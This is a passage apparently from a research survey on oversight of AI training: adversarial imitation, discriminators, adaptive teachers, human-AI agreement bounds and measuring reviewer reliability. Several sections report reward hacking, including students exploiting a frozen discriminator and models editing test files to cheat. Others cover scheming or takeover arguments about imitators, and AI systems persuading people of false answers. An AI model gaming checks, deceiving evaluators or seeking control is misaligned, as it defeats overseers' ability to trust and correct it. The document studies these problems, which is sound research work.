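*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, offers an alternative. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a *generator* learns to produce samples that a second network, the *discriminator*, cannot tell from real data. In Christiano's version, the source of the real data cooperates. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that acts as the discriminator. The task might be to write an explanatory document of a given quality, and nobody needs a formal test of whether a document is good enough. Each round has three steps:

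1. Hugh does the task. He must always succeed, but within that limit he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
2. Arthur produces an output of its own. Arthur has no information about the goal, and its training rewards it only for making Eva take its work for Hugh's.
3. Eva examines the outputs and guesses which came from whom. Everyone then adjusts, and the game repeats.

The game ends when Eva cannot tell Hugh and Arthur apart, Hugh cannot succeed while looking like Arthur, or Arthur cannot look like Hugh.

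Christiano says that this procedure can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. The intersection can do a task only if both can do it in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection cannot move at all.

To see why, suppose training has ended and Arthur still cannot do the task. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Arthur from Hugh. Eva's classifier must then divide all the successful ways of doing the task into a set *H*, labelled "Hugh", and a set *A*, labelled "Arthur". Arthur cannot find any method in *H*, because otherwise it would use that method and pass as Hugh. Similarly, Hugh cannot find any method in *A*, or he would use it and pass as Arthur. Training can therefore fail only if Eva can learn a division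 with both properties.

No such division exists for the blocks. Eva has to label a ten-second stack either "Hugh" or "Arthur". If she labels it "Hugh", Arthur can pass as Hugh by stacking slowly. If she labels it "Arthur", Hugh can slow down, and then slow stacking becomes the behaviour to imitate. Once Hugh takes ten seconds and always succeeds, a collapsed pile shows that the stacker was Arthur, so Arthur's best imitation is to stack slowly too, which is what the designers wanted.

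The result could be different if the robot's arm had a tremor that it could not suppress and Hugh could not fake. Eva could then recognise every stack from the tremor, and Arthur might never learn, even though nobody cares about the tremor.

### Apprenticeship learning and a video game

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano matches his three players to the parts of a related 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Hugh corresponds to the expert demonstrator, Eva to a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far, and Arthur to a reinforcement learning algorithm that searches for a policy the classifier will label as the expert. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function, but it does not have to match what the expert is trying to achieve.

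Their guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learning algorithm can optimise any such sum as well as the expert can. Christiano was interested in cases where the learner cannot match the expert. He imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the AI cannot learn to. Eva may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy this rule chases stars it never gets and may score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways.

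In Christiano's version, the human examines the rule. If the classifier is simple, he might read the weights directly. Otherwise, he can play and see what makes Eva guess "human". Then he stops collecting stars and tries to score as highly as he can while looking like the AI. Eva learns a new rule, and the process repeats. If the human and the AI move through the game in different ways, the human can direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that Eva can no longer identify him by his movements.

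Christiano recommends training Eva against all the strategies Arthur has used so far. If Eva trains only against the latest one, the two can end up in a cycle, with Arthur returning to earlier strategies that Eva no longer recognises.

### Consulting a human on a few decisions

Playing every round with a human would take a lot of work, so *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a version in which Arthur normally proposes an action and the system carries it out. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects an error, the system pauses before acting. Hugh then studies the situation and questions Eva to learn how it will judge. Neither of them has seen Arthur's proposal. Hugh chooses an action that he approves of and that Eva is likely to attribute to Arthur. Eva receives both actions and guesses which one is Arthur's. It gets 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur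 gets the opposite score. Because Arthur cannot tell in advance which decisions will be checked, it chooses every action as if the game were about to take place.

A theorem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) supports the general idea of asking rarely, though for a demonstrator who does not adapt. It concerns an imitator that starts with no knowledge and can hand decisions to the demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit. Meanwhile, the imitator's requests for help rapidly become less frequent. This imitator is still too demanding to compute exactly.

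### Does only the human aim at results?

Christiano's safety argument is that Hugh is the only player trying to achieve anything beyond the game. Arthur and Eva are trained on guesses about who did what. Hugh is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic action, so a catastrophic action that Eva can recognise is evidence that Arthur chose it. Arthur therefore has an incentive to avoid such actions, and the operators can also block any action that Eva confidently attributes to Arthur.

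Arthur still searches for whatever will fool Eva, which is a milder form of the problem with approval. Cohen once raised the more extreme possibility that the generator would have an incentive to take over the world to shut off the discriminator. He withdrew this for current adversarial networks, because their generators receive only training updates from the discriminator and have no concept of it as an object in the world. He also suspected that meeting halfway does no better than plain imitation, but in the blocks example it produces a useful policy and plain imitation does not.

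The argument also depends on how good Eva is. Most of the evidence comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, researchers collect an expert's actions beforehand, train a discriminator to estimate whether an action came from the expert or the policy, and use that estimate to reward the policy. The policy corresponds to Arthur and the discriminator to Eva, but the expert, who corresponds to Hugh, cannot adapt because the researchers never go back to the expert during training. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, warns that training can be unstable. If the experts used different strategies, the policy may also average them into behaviour that no expert would show.

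Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) applied the method to language models in *Escaping the Verifier*, training a single model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it is given this answer and an expert's, reasons about both, and either identifies the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer correctly, and the policy is rewarded when its answer is mistaken for the expert's. Each receives a smaller reward for a tie. The training data contained expert answers but no reasoning, and no program checked the policy's answers.

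One task was to combine four numbers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this method reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning on the same answers and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a program that checks the result. On general mathematics problems, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, a model of the same size reached 41.3%, compared with 50.9% for reinforcement learning with the checking program. In poetry writing, with GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model beat the human expert's poem in 25.0% of comparisons, up from 5.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

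These results suggest that a discriminator can learn to recognise success to some extent without being told what success is. But this depends on the design. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, and to 36.9% when they made the critic judge answers one at a time. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 35.7%, so either change removed most of the benefit.

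In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs, using rewards from a discriminator that had learned from human-written fixes. The rewards taught the models to make small edits, as people do, but did not make their fixes more accurate. The researchers reason that the size of an edit is directly visible in the examples, while its correctness is only implicit.

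Their solution was to multiply the discriminator's score by the result of the tests:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes the tests}] \times D(\text{output}),$$

where *D* is the estimated probability that a person wrote the output. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small, whereas models trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite the whole program. This is a good way to obtain readable fixes. It also gives up Christiano's safety argument, because the policy now earns reward for achieving a result.

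### Misleading cues and moving targets

Discriminators for language models also learn rules like the one about the star. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs the full text of human and AI stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert reasoning as good and all the policy's reasoning as bad teaches a critic to recognise style instead of quality. The paper's method instead labels the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and inserts errors into the expert's reasoning to create bad examples in the expert's style.

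Damani and colleagues got better results by showing the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. In the video game example, this is like hiding the stars from Eva, whereas Christiano wanted Hugh to stop collecting them. Hiding a cue takes less effort, but researchers have to know about the cue in advance, and they can't hide one that is inseparable from the work.

The discriminator also has to keep training alongside the policy. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. When they froze the discriminator, the student was exploiting it after about 300 training steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When they kept training the discriminator, the student did not do this over thousands of steps.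 A student with 14 billion parameters averaged 52.1 from a GPT-4o judge, about the same as the teacher's 51.7. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers gave 50.6.

Both players also needed ordinary training first. When the student had not had this training, the discriminator could easily tell the two models apart at the start, and the final result was worse. This fits Christiano's remark that adversarial training needs Eva and Arthur to be roughly evenly matched.

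His advice to train Eva on old strategies has some support too. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) replaced half of each batch of the discriminator's training data with comparisons from recent earlier versions of the student. For two student models, this raised average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on new answers alone. The discriminator's accuracy dropped below chance once during training, compared with six times without the old answers. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, removing the store of past answers reduced accuracy on mathematics from 41.3% to 35.4%.

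None of this removes the problem with the blocks. Ma and colleagues show that, for an ideal discriminator trained on the student's current answers, the reward for an answer *y* is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{P_{\text{student}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Averaged over the student's own answers, this is −KL(student‖teacher) plus a constant. A student that maximises it therefore minimises the same divergence under which the robot's best imitation was to fail every time. In a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, a student trained this way concentrated on the parts of the teacher's behaviour it could reproduce, while a fine-tuned student spread its probability over everything the teacher did. The researchers consider this concentration an advantage. It probably was for their language models, which could already write reasonable answers, but the only part of the teacher's behaviour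 that the robot can reproduce is the collapsed pile.

### Teachers that adapt to their students

Robotics researchers have had more reason to change the demonstrator (the teacher), because it is often an AI policy with better information than the student. A teacher might receive the exact position of every obstacle in a simulator, while the student has only a camera. The student cannot copy behaviour that depends on information it lacks.

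*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image, while the student receives the whole image. The teacher can answer at once, so it never demonstrates how to find the relevant part and zoom in, and reweighting its answers can't teach the student to do so. Similarly, the robot should stack slowly, but the person never demonstrates slow stacking.

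Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the teacher to avoid such situations. The teacher maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi_S(\cdot|s))\big],$$

where *r* is the task reward and the second term penalises situations *s* in which the student would act differently. Meanwhile, the student learns to imitate the teacher. In one test, a maze contained safe paths and lava that only the teacher could tell apart. An ordinary teacher took the short route through the maze, and its students failed. The adapted teacher walked around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

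In another test, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The adapted teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the student's camera view of the handle. The students succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 61% when the teacher wasn't adapted to what they could imitate. For a drone flying between obstacles, the figures were 46% and 38%.

The penalty makes the teacher give up some reward, and its weight needs tuning. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts the teacher's information instead. It trains two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, to produce the same representation whenever the teacher and student are in the same situation. The teacher then learns to act using only this representation, and the student uses the same policy with its own encoder. The table gives the students' success rates in three simulated navigation tasks.

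| Task | Plain copying | Messikommer and colleagues' method | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target corner that only the teacher can see | 24% | 37% | 100% |
| Avoid obstacles while seeing only what is in front | 12% | 74% | 100% |
| Collect objects in a 3D room | 28% | 49% | 98% |

With the penalty, the teacher's own success rate fell to between 93% and 95%, while RAIL's teachers reached at least 99%. In the corner task, Mammadov and colleagues tested whether another network could recover the target from the teacher's representation. That network was right 25.4% of the time, about the 25% expected by chance with four corners, so the teacher had to search as the student would. When they let the task reward change the representation, it again contained the hidden information, and the student's success rate fell to 28%.

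In these experiments, a demonstrator that takes the learner's limits into account can teach it much more, which supports the part of Christiano's proposal that adversarial imitation leaves out. But the demonstrators are AI policies trained to maximise a task reward, so the experiments don't test his claim that only a human aims at results. The demonstrators also adapt through calculations over thousands of simulated attempts, whereas a person would have to understand what distinguishes their behaviour from the learner's and find another way to succeed.

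None of these experiments includes a human who does this. Christiano suggests that Eva could help by giving detailed feedback, using a model that people can inspect, or explaining its judgements. Hugh could read the rule about the star from the weights of a linear classifier, but not from those of a large language model. Cai and colleagues suggest future work on a critic whose rewards are easier to interpret. Nobody has yet tested the version with rare consultation or the use of AI assistants to help a person impersonate an AI.

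Even if all this worked, behaviour that both Hugh and Arthur can produce might be much less capable than what either could do alone. Christiano proposed amplifying Hugh with AI assistants, as with approval-directed agents, but he was less certain how often that would work here.

### The dispute over the safety of imitation

If a very capable AI could imitate people accurately, training the human demonstrator as well as the AI would matter less. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a system would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should not make such an obvious mistake.

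Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter consider describe a process inside the imitator that pursues its own ends. David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn to pursue goals optimally, which could include seizing control. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human behaviour is optimal in that sense, so the training data would contradict the simpler idea. A model that acted like a human in most situations and optimally in a few would be more complicated than one that always acted like a human.

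Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system must decide what to think about to predict well, and that the part making this decision might seek control over humanity to improve the system's predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation. It can explain everything it has observed without a model of how it might affect the outside world, so it is unlikely to develop one.

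In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a learned system could behave well during training solely to preserve its goals for later. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation. To imitate well, such a system must contain a component that works out what a human would do. The scheming component only approves that answer and doesn't improve accuracy, so training should gradually remove it or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

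The paper's argument is strongest for an imitator that closely matches people in the situations it will face. It does not establish what errors a weaker imitator would make, and, as in the blocks example, the best available imitation can differ from the original in the respect that matters most. The historical record is also weak evidence about situations no human has been in. No human has taken total control of humanity, but none has had the opportunities that a much more capable system might have. The paper defends only supervised imitation, so its argument does not cover a policy like Arthur that learns by reinforcement to fool a discriminator.

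Cohen and Hutter are wary of combining imitation with reward. RLHF uses a KL penalty to keep a policy near its starting model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty does not reliably prevent bad behaviour when the starting model only predicts what a trusted policy would do.

Damani and colleagues tested a KL penalty in a task where models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code and could cheat by editing the file that tested their answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning on the test result cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength tried. When the researchers multiplied the test result by a discriminator's score, the rate fell to 1%, even though another AI model had written the demonstrations and 10% of them contained cheating. Their explanation is that a KL penalty compares outputs token by token,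 and a solution that cheats can share most of its tokens with an honest one. A discriminator scores the whole output, so once cheating became common, it could learn to treat an edited test file as a sign that the policy had written the answer.

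## How much communication a human and an AI need to reach agreement

Demonstrations and ratings carry information from a person to an AI system. But the system may know things the person does not, such as what a piece of code does in an unusual case. If the two exchanged judgements until they agreed, their agreed judgement might be a better training signal than the person's first verdict. Agreement here means that the two parties' estimates of the same quantity are close, which is different from several raters choosing the same label.

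### With a common prior

Suppose a reviewer and an AI system each estimate the probability that a software patch is safe to release. The reviewer knows how customers use the software, and the system has read all the code. They have a *common prior* if they would have agreed on the probability of every possible situation before learning any of this. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two honest, rational parties have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates are equal. Neither party has to reveal its evidence, because a rational party's estimate is a clue to what that party has seen.

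Aumann's theorem doesn't limit the length of the conversation. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson found a limit for a simple procedure in which the parties take turns announcing their current estimates and update after each message. If agreement means that the probability, under their common prior, of their estimates differing by more than ε is at most δ, they reach it after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

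The proof follows the average square of the latest estimate. If *p*ₜ is the estimate announced in message *t*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}^2] = \mathbb{E}[p_t^2] + \mathbb{E}[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2].$$

Until the parties agree, successive estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, so each message adds more than δε² to the average squared estimate. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so this average cannot exceed 1, and the parties must agree within 1/(δε²) messages. With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages.

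This bound does not depend on the number of possible situations. Aaronson also shows that two bits per message are enough to indicate whether an estimate is higher than, lower than or close to what an onlooker would expect. His proof for these short messages has a constant of 3,072, which he did not try to reduce, so in the example it guarantees agreement within about three million messages.

The parties in these proofs argue differently from people. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. After she tells him her estimate, she should expect his new one to be 90% on average. Parties with limited computing power can imitate this kind of reasoning, but Aaronson's method takes a number of steps exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion at these tolerances.

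### Without a common prior

A person and an AI system learn about the world in such different ways that they are unlikely to have a common prior. Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped the assumption and allowed for several objectives and more than two agents. The latest version has a new title, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). Its bounds depend on five quantities:

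- *M* is the number of tasks. Each has its own objective, such as helpfulness or privacy, which gives every possible state of the task a score from 0 to 1.
- *N* is the number of agents, human and AI.
- *D* is the number of possible states of a task.
- ε is the largest gap between two agents' expected scores that counts as agreement.
- δ is the acceptable probability of missing that target on any task.

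Nayebi assumes that agents with limited computing power can score any state they are given and can sample from one another's beliefs. Nobody has to write an objective down as a formula, since a reviewer could do the scoring by saying how good a patch would be in a described situation. Asking a person to sample from an AI system's beliefs is much stranger.

Agents without such limits reach agreement after a number of messages of order

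$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

For two agents and one task, leaving out constants, this is *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). The upper bound has not changed since the first version.

The *D* comes from finding a common prior. Each agent starts with the states sorted into groups, and it cannot tell apart the states within a group. A surprising message splits at least one group, and an agent with *D* states can make at most *D* − 1 splits. Eventually the agents' beliefs fit some common prior. They adopt it and then follow Aaronson's procedure.

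Suppose 30 yes-or-no features describe the patch and the circumstances in which customers will run it. Then *D* is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages with a common prior and 10,000 plus *D* without one. Only the *D* term is due to the missing prior. The bound also rises from 1,000 to 10,000 because Nayebi's formula for many agents contains δ² where Aaronson's theorem for two contains δ. Two agents who have built a common prior could use Aaronson's theorem instead.

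A lower bound states how much communication the hardest cases require. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, no procedure can manage with fewer than about *MN*² log(1/ε) bits. In the example this is only a handful of bits, so the general bounds leave an enormous gap. The newer version narrows it for procedures in which each bit shifts the odds between states by a limited factor and the agents build their common prior in a particular way. These need at least

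$$MN^2\,[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)]$$

bits in the worst case, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. With ν = 0.1, that is over 100 million bits for the patch. In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi still presented the bounds in this form.

### What the bounds imply for training

Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable and that developers should settle on a small set of objectives. The general lower bound supports this less than it seems to. It shows that some combination of objectives and priors requires a lot of communication, but people may not have that combination. The bound also grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, *M*. The amount of communication becomes enormous if each of a billion states has its own objective, but a single value such as honesty covers many situations.

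Nayebi studies ideal agents on the grounds that real ones can only do worse. That argument supports the lower bounds but makes the upper bounds less informative, since a billion messages may be far more than the task needs. If the reviewer and the AI system know all 30 features between them, they can list them in 30 bits and score the result. The upper bound also has to cover cases where neither knows some of the features and they disagree about how likely the possibilities are.

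Structure in the task can also shrink *D*. If only ten of the features affect the score, *D* is 1,024 and the total is about 11,000 messages. Dividing the features into ten objectives of three features each reduces *D* to 8, but the bound rises to about ten million messages because its other term grows with *M*³. A language model also starts with a lot of information about what people want, learned from text that costs far less per bit than a reviewer's answers. This should bring the model's prior closer to people's.

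Nayebi maps the framework onto RLHF, with raters as agents and ratings as messages. If the formula is applied literally, going from two agents to 40, roughly the number of contractors who worked on InstructGPT, multiplies the second term by 20⁷, or 1.28 billion. But the formula does not predict how many ratings developers need, because it applies to agents who keep revising their estimates until they all agree. RLHF raters do not do this, and developers fit one reward model to ratings that still conflict.

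The worst cases may be rare, but training can make them matter. At δ = 0.1 the parties may still disagree in a tenth of situations, and a policy that maximises the agreed score has an incentive to bring those situations about. Nayebi goes further and calls reward hacking inevitable in large state spaces. Part of the argument is a case in which two agents' priors differ by a tiny amount ν because of a rare event. A procedure that relies on sampling then needs at least about 1/ν samples, or a million if ν is one in a million. This proves that sampling can miss a rare disaster, but not that every policy will find one. Nayebi's advice to concentrate oversight on safety-critical situations is sensible whether or not reward hacking is inevitable.

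### Protocols that ordinary learners can run

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of perfect rationality with a condition that ordinary learning algorithms can meet. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss one patient after another and learn the true outcome after each conversation. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the patients it gives a 70% chance of recovery do recover. *Conversation calibration* requires this to hold separately for each estimate the other party has just given. For example, among patients for whom the doctor said 40% and the model replied 70%, 70% should recover.

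If both parties meet this condition over a long enough series of patients, their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This matches Aaronson's bound and doesn't require a common prior. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones. Suppose instead that the parties only name the treatment they consider best, and that they agree when each finds the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The limit then falls to 1/(εδ), which is 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1.

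Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that does its part in reaching agreement, but the doctor still has to do the same. Their approach requires a long record of true outcomes instead of a common prior. That requirement is a serious limitation for training on work that nobody can check.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested the idea on language models. Two agents each saw half the cells of a small maze and exchanged messages about the next move. Stating probabilities generally worked no better than naming a move. The researchers then trained a small network, on 100 mazes with known solutions, to correct each stated probability using the previous message. After four rounds, this correction had at least doubled the success rate of all four models. Some of the gain came simply from favoring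 two directions. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano a simple rule against moving up or left did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule.

Communicating more did not help the agents. Those that passed on their full responses solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when it saw the whole maze.

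### When agreement is evidence of truth

Aaronson points out that two agents who ignored their evidence and both said 50% would agree before exchanging any messages. Careful parties can also agree too soon. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example equivalent to two coin tosses. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and the question is whether the coins differ. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although telling each other what they saw would settle the question. The same problem could arise with a patch that works only when a setting in the code matches one on the customer's machine, if each party knows only one of the settings.

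Collina and colleagues prove that suitably calibrated agreement produces accurate predictions under a *weak learning* condition. The condition requires that whenever a model with both parties' information can beat a constant guess, some model with only one party's information can also beat it, at least slightly. The coins fail this condition because neither is useful alone. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) offers a different protocol that works under strictly weaker assumptions. It also shows that the value of merely reaching agreement can fall exponentially as a problem requires more communication.

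The form of the messages matters too. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which two rational parties tell each other only which action they prefer, and they repeat the first choice in every round. That choice is wrong a quarter of the time. If they exchanged probabilities instead, they would reach the best decision.

All these results assume honest parties. An AI system rewarded for agreement can get it by adopting the person's view or by persuading the person of something false. Shi and colleagues imitated the first behaviour in small models trained on the mazes by distorting the models' confidence and pulling each estimate towards the previous speaker's. Success fell from round to round, but correcting each message in light of the one before recovered nearly all of the loss.

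If the AI system may be dishonest, its agreement with a person is worth little unless the person has made checks that a false claim would probably fail. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many checks are enough. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

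$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1 - q).$$

The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*, and a single failed check ends the review. A person who will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a false claim waits until the evidence reaches 20 before accepting it. This limit on the risk holds whatever the AI system says, provided that *q* and *c* are right.

A quick random test can check a claimed product of two large matrices, and a wrong answer passes it at most half the time. If the person does the test correctly 99% of the time, *q̄* is 0.505, and five passes raise the evidence to about 30. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. With similar assumed figures, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five checks accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. Spending the same effort on one direct multiplication gives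 6.2% for false products and 94% for true ones, which misses the 5% target for false acceptances.

Random checks work badly when there may be only one fault among many details. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time with 90% reliability. If only one requirement fails, *q* is 0.99 and *q̄* is 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the fault at most 1% of the time.

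Nobody has measured *c* for people in such reviews. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the formal checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged, and 15% of the wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of cases, depending on the instructions.

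On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was not evidence that an answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same test, it accepted 73% of the correct first answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

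## Measuring whether people can judge the task

A person's agreement with an AI system is evidence that the system is right only if that person usually notices when it is wrong. Developers cannot check this from ratings given during training, because nobody knows the right answers to those tasks. They can check it before training by having people judge answers to tasks where the developers already know the right answers.

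### A trial run with known answers

Suppose a company wants reviewers to judge the patches that its bug-fixing agent writes. Before training starts, it can run a trial:

1. Collect patches with gold labels. An expert might spend a day on each one, or the developers might plant bugs in patches that they know to work.
2. Hide the labels from the reviewers, along with the verdicts of any automatic checker.
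3. Give the reviewers the same instructions, tools and minutes per patch that they will have during training.
4. Compare their verdicts with the labels and count the two kinds of error separately.

A *false positive* is a wrong output that the evaluator accepts, and a *false negative* is a right output that the evaluator rejects. Here are invented results for two reviewers who each judge 140 good patches and 60 bad ones:

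| | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 133 of 140 | 24 of 60 | 84.5% |
| Reviewer B | 112 of 140 | 3 of 60 | 84.5% |

A and B are equally accurate, but A accepts 40% of the bad patches and B only 5%. A is the more dangerous evaluator to train on, because the agent can learn to write the kind of bad patch that A accepts. When B rejects good patches, the main harm is wasted work. In the trial, 15% of the patches that A accepts are bad. If the agent came to write bad patches 80% of the time, that share would rise to 63%, even if A's error rates stayed the same. Sixty bad patches are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate at which A accepts bad patches could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 52%.

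Even specialists can do badly in such a trial. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. Each chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The team made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, so it only had to confirm the error rather than verify the whole claim. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. One in five test claims was sound, so even if the specialists wrongly rejected all of those, they must also have misjudged at least about a quarter of the faulty ones. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds of auditing verdicts from AI agents.

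### What agreement between raters shows

Many projects have no gold labels and report how often their raters agree. Raw agreement flatters raters who accept nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers each accept 80% of patches and agree on 80% of them. If they decided at random at those rates, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the patches and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree on 68% without reading any code. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

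$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375,$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. If the reviewers each accepted half the patches, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. If each accepted 95% at random, they would agree on 90.5% of patches with a kappa of 0. The InstructGPT labellers, who agreed on 73% of comparisons, come out at about 0.46 if chance agreement is 50%.

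Raters should also give the same item the same label each time. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checks whether the numbers in AI-written papers match the experiments behind them. To test an annotator's consistency, it had one annotator relabel 20 earlier claims that had been renamed and shuffled.

Low agreement can mean careless raters or an unclear question. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI news reports reached only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. One claim said that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy problem in the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ on how many states the evidence had to cover. The experts were asked for reasons as well as labels, so the project could trace such disagreements and have senior experts settle them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people independently labeled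 120 agent episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. They found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had complied with a policy, although both read the same policy document.

High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. If two reviewers both ignore code that runs only on old machines, they may accept the same 24 bad patches and agree on everything else. Their kappa is then 1, but each has a false positive rate of 40%. A third reviewer with the same habits would not reveal the problem. For this reason, Huang and colleagues object to using agreement as a stand-in for correctness, and their hidden claims are a way to avoid the problem.

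### AI graders fitted to human labels

People are slow to judge outputs, so developers often want a language model to judge most of them. They divide a set of human-labelled outputs in two. On the first part, they compare the model's verdicts with the human labels, read the disagreements and revise the grading instructions, perhaps adding examples of cases the model gets wrong. If the model reports a probability, they can also change the threshold for accepting an output. Raising it from 50% to 80% reduces false positives but increases false negatives. They then test the model on the second part, because instructions tuned to one set of labels may do worse on another. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends that the human raters not know the model's verdicts or the result the researchers hope for.

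The rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting answers matter here too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, sometimes because a correct answer lacked detail, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. The two human raters agreed unusually well (kappa of 0.88) because they had the official answers and the relevant legal documents.

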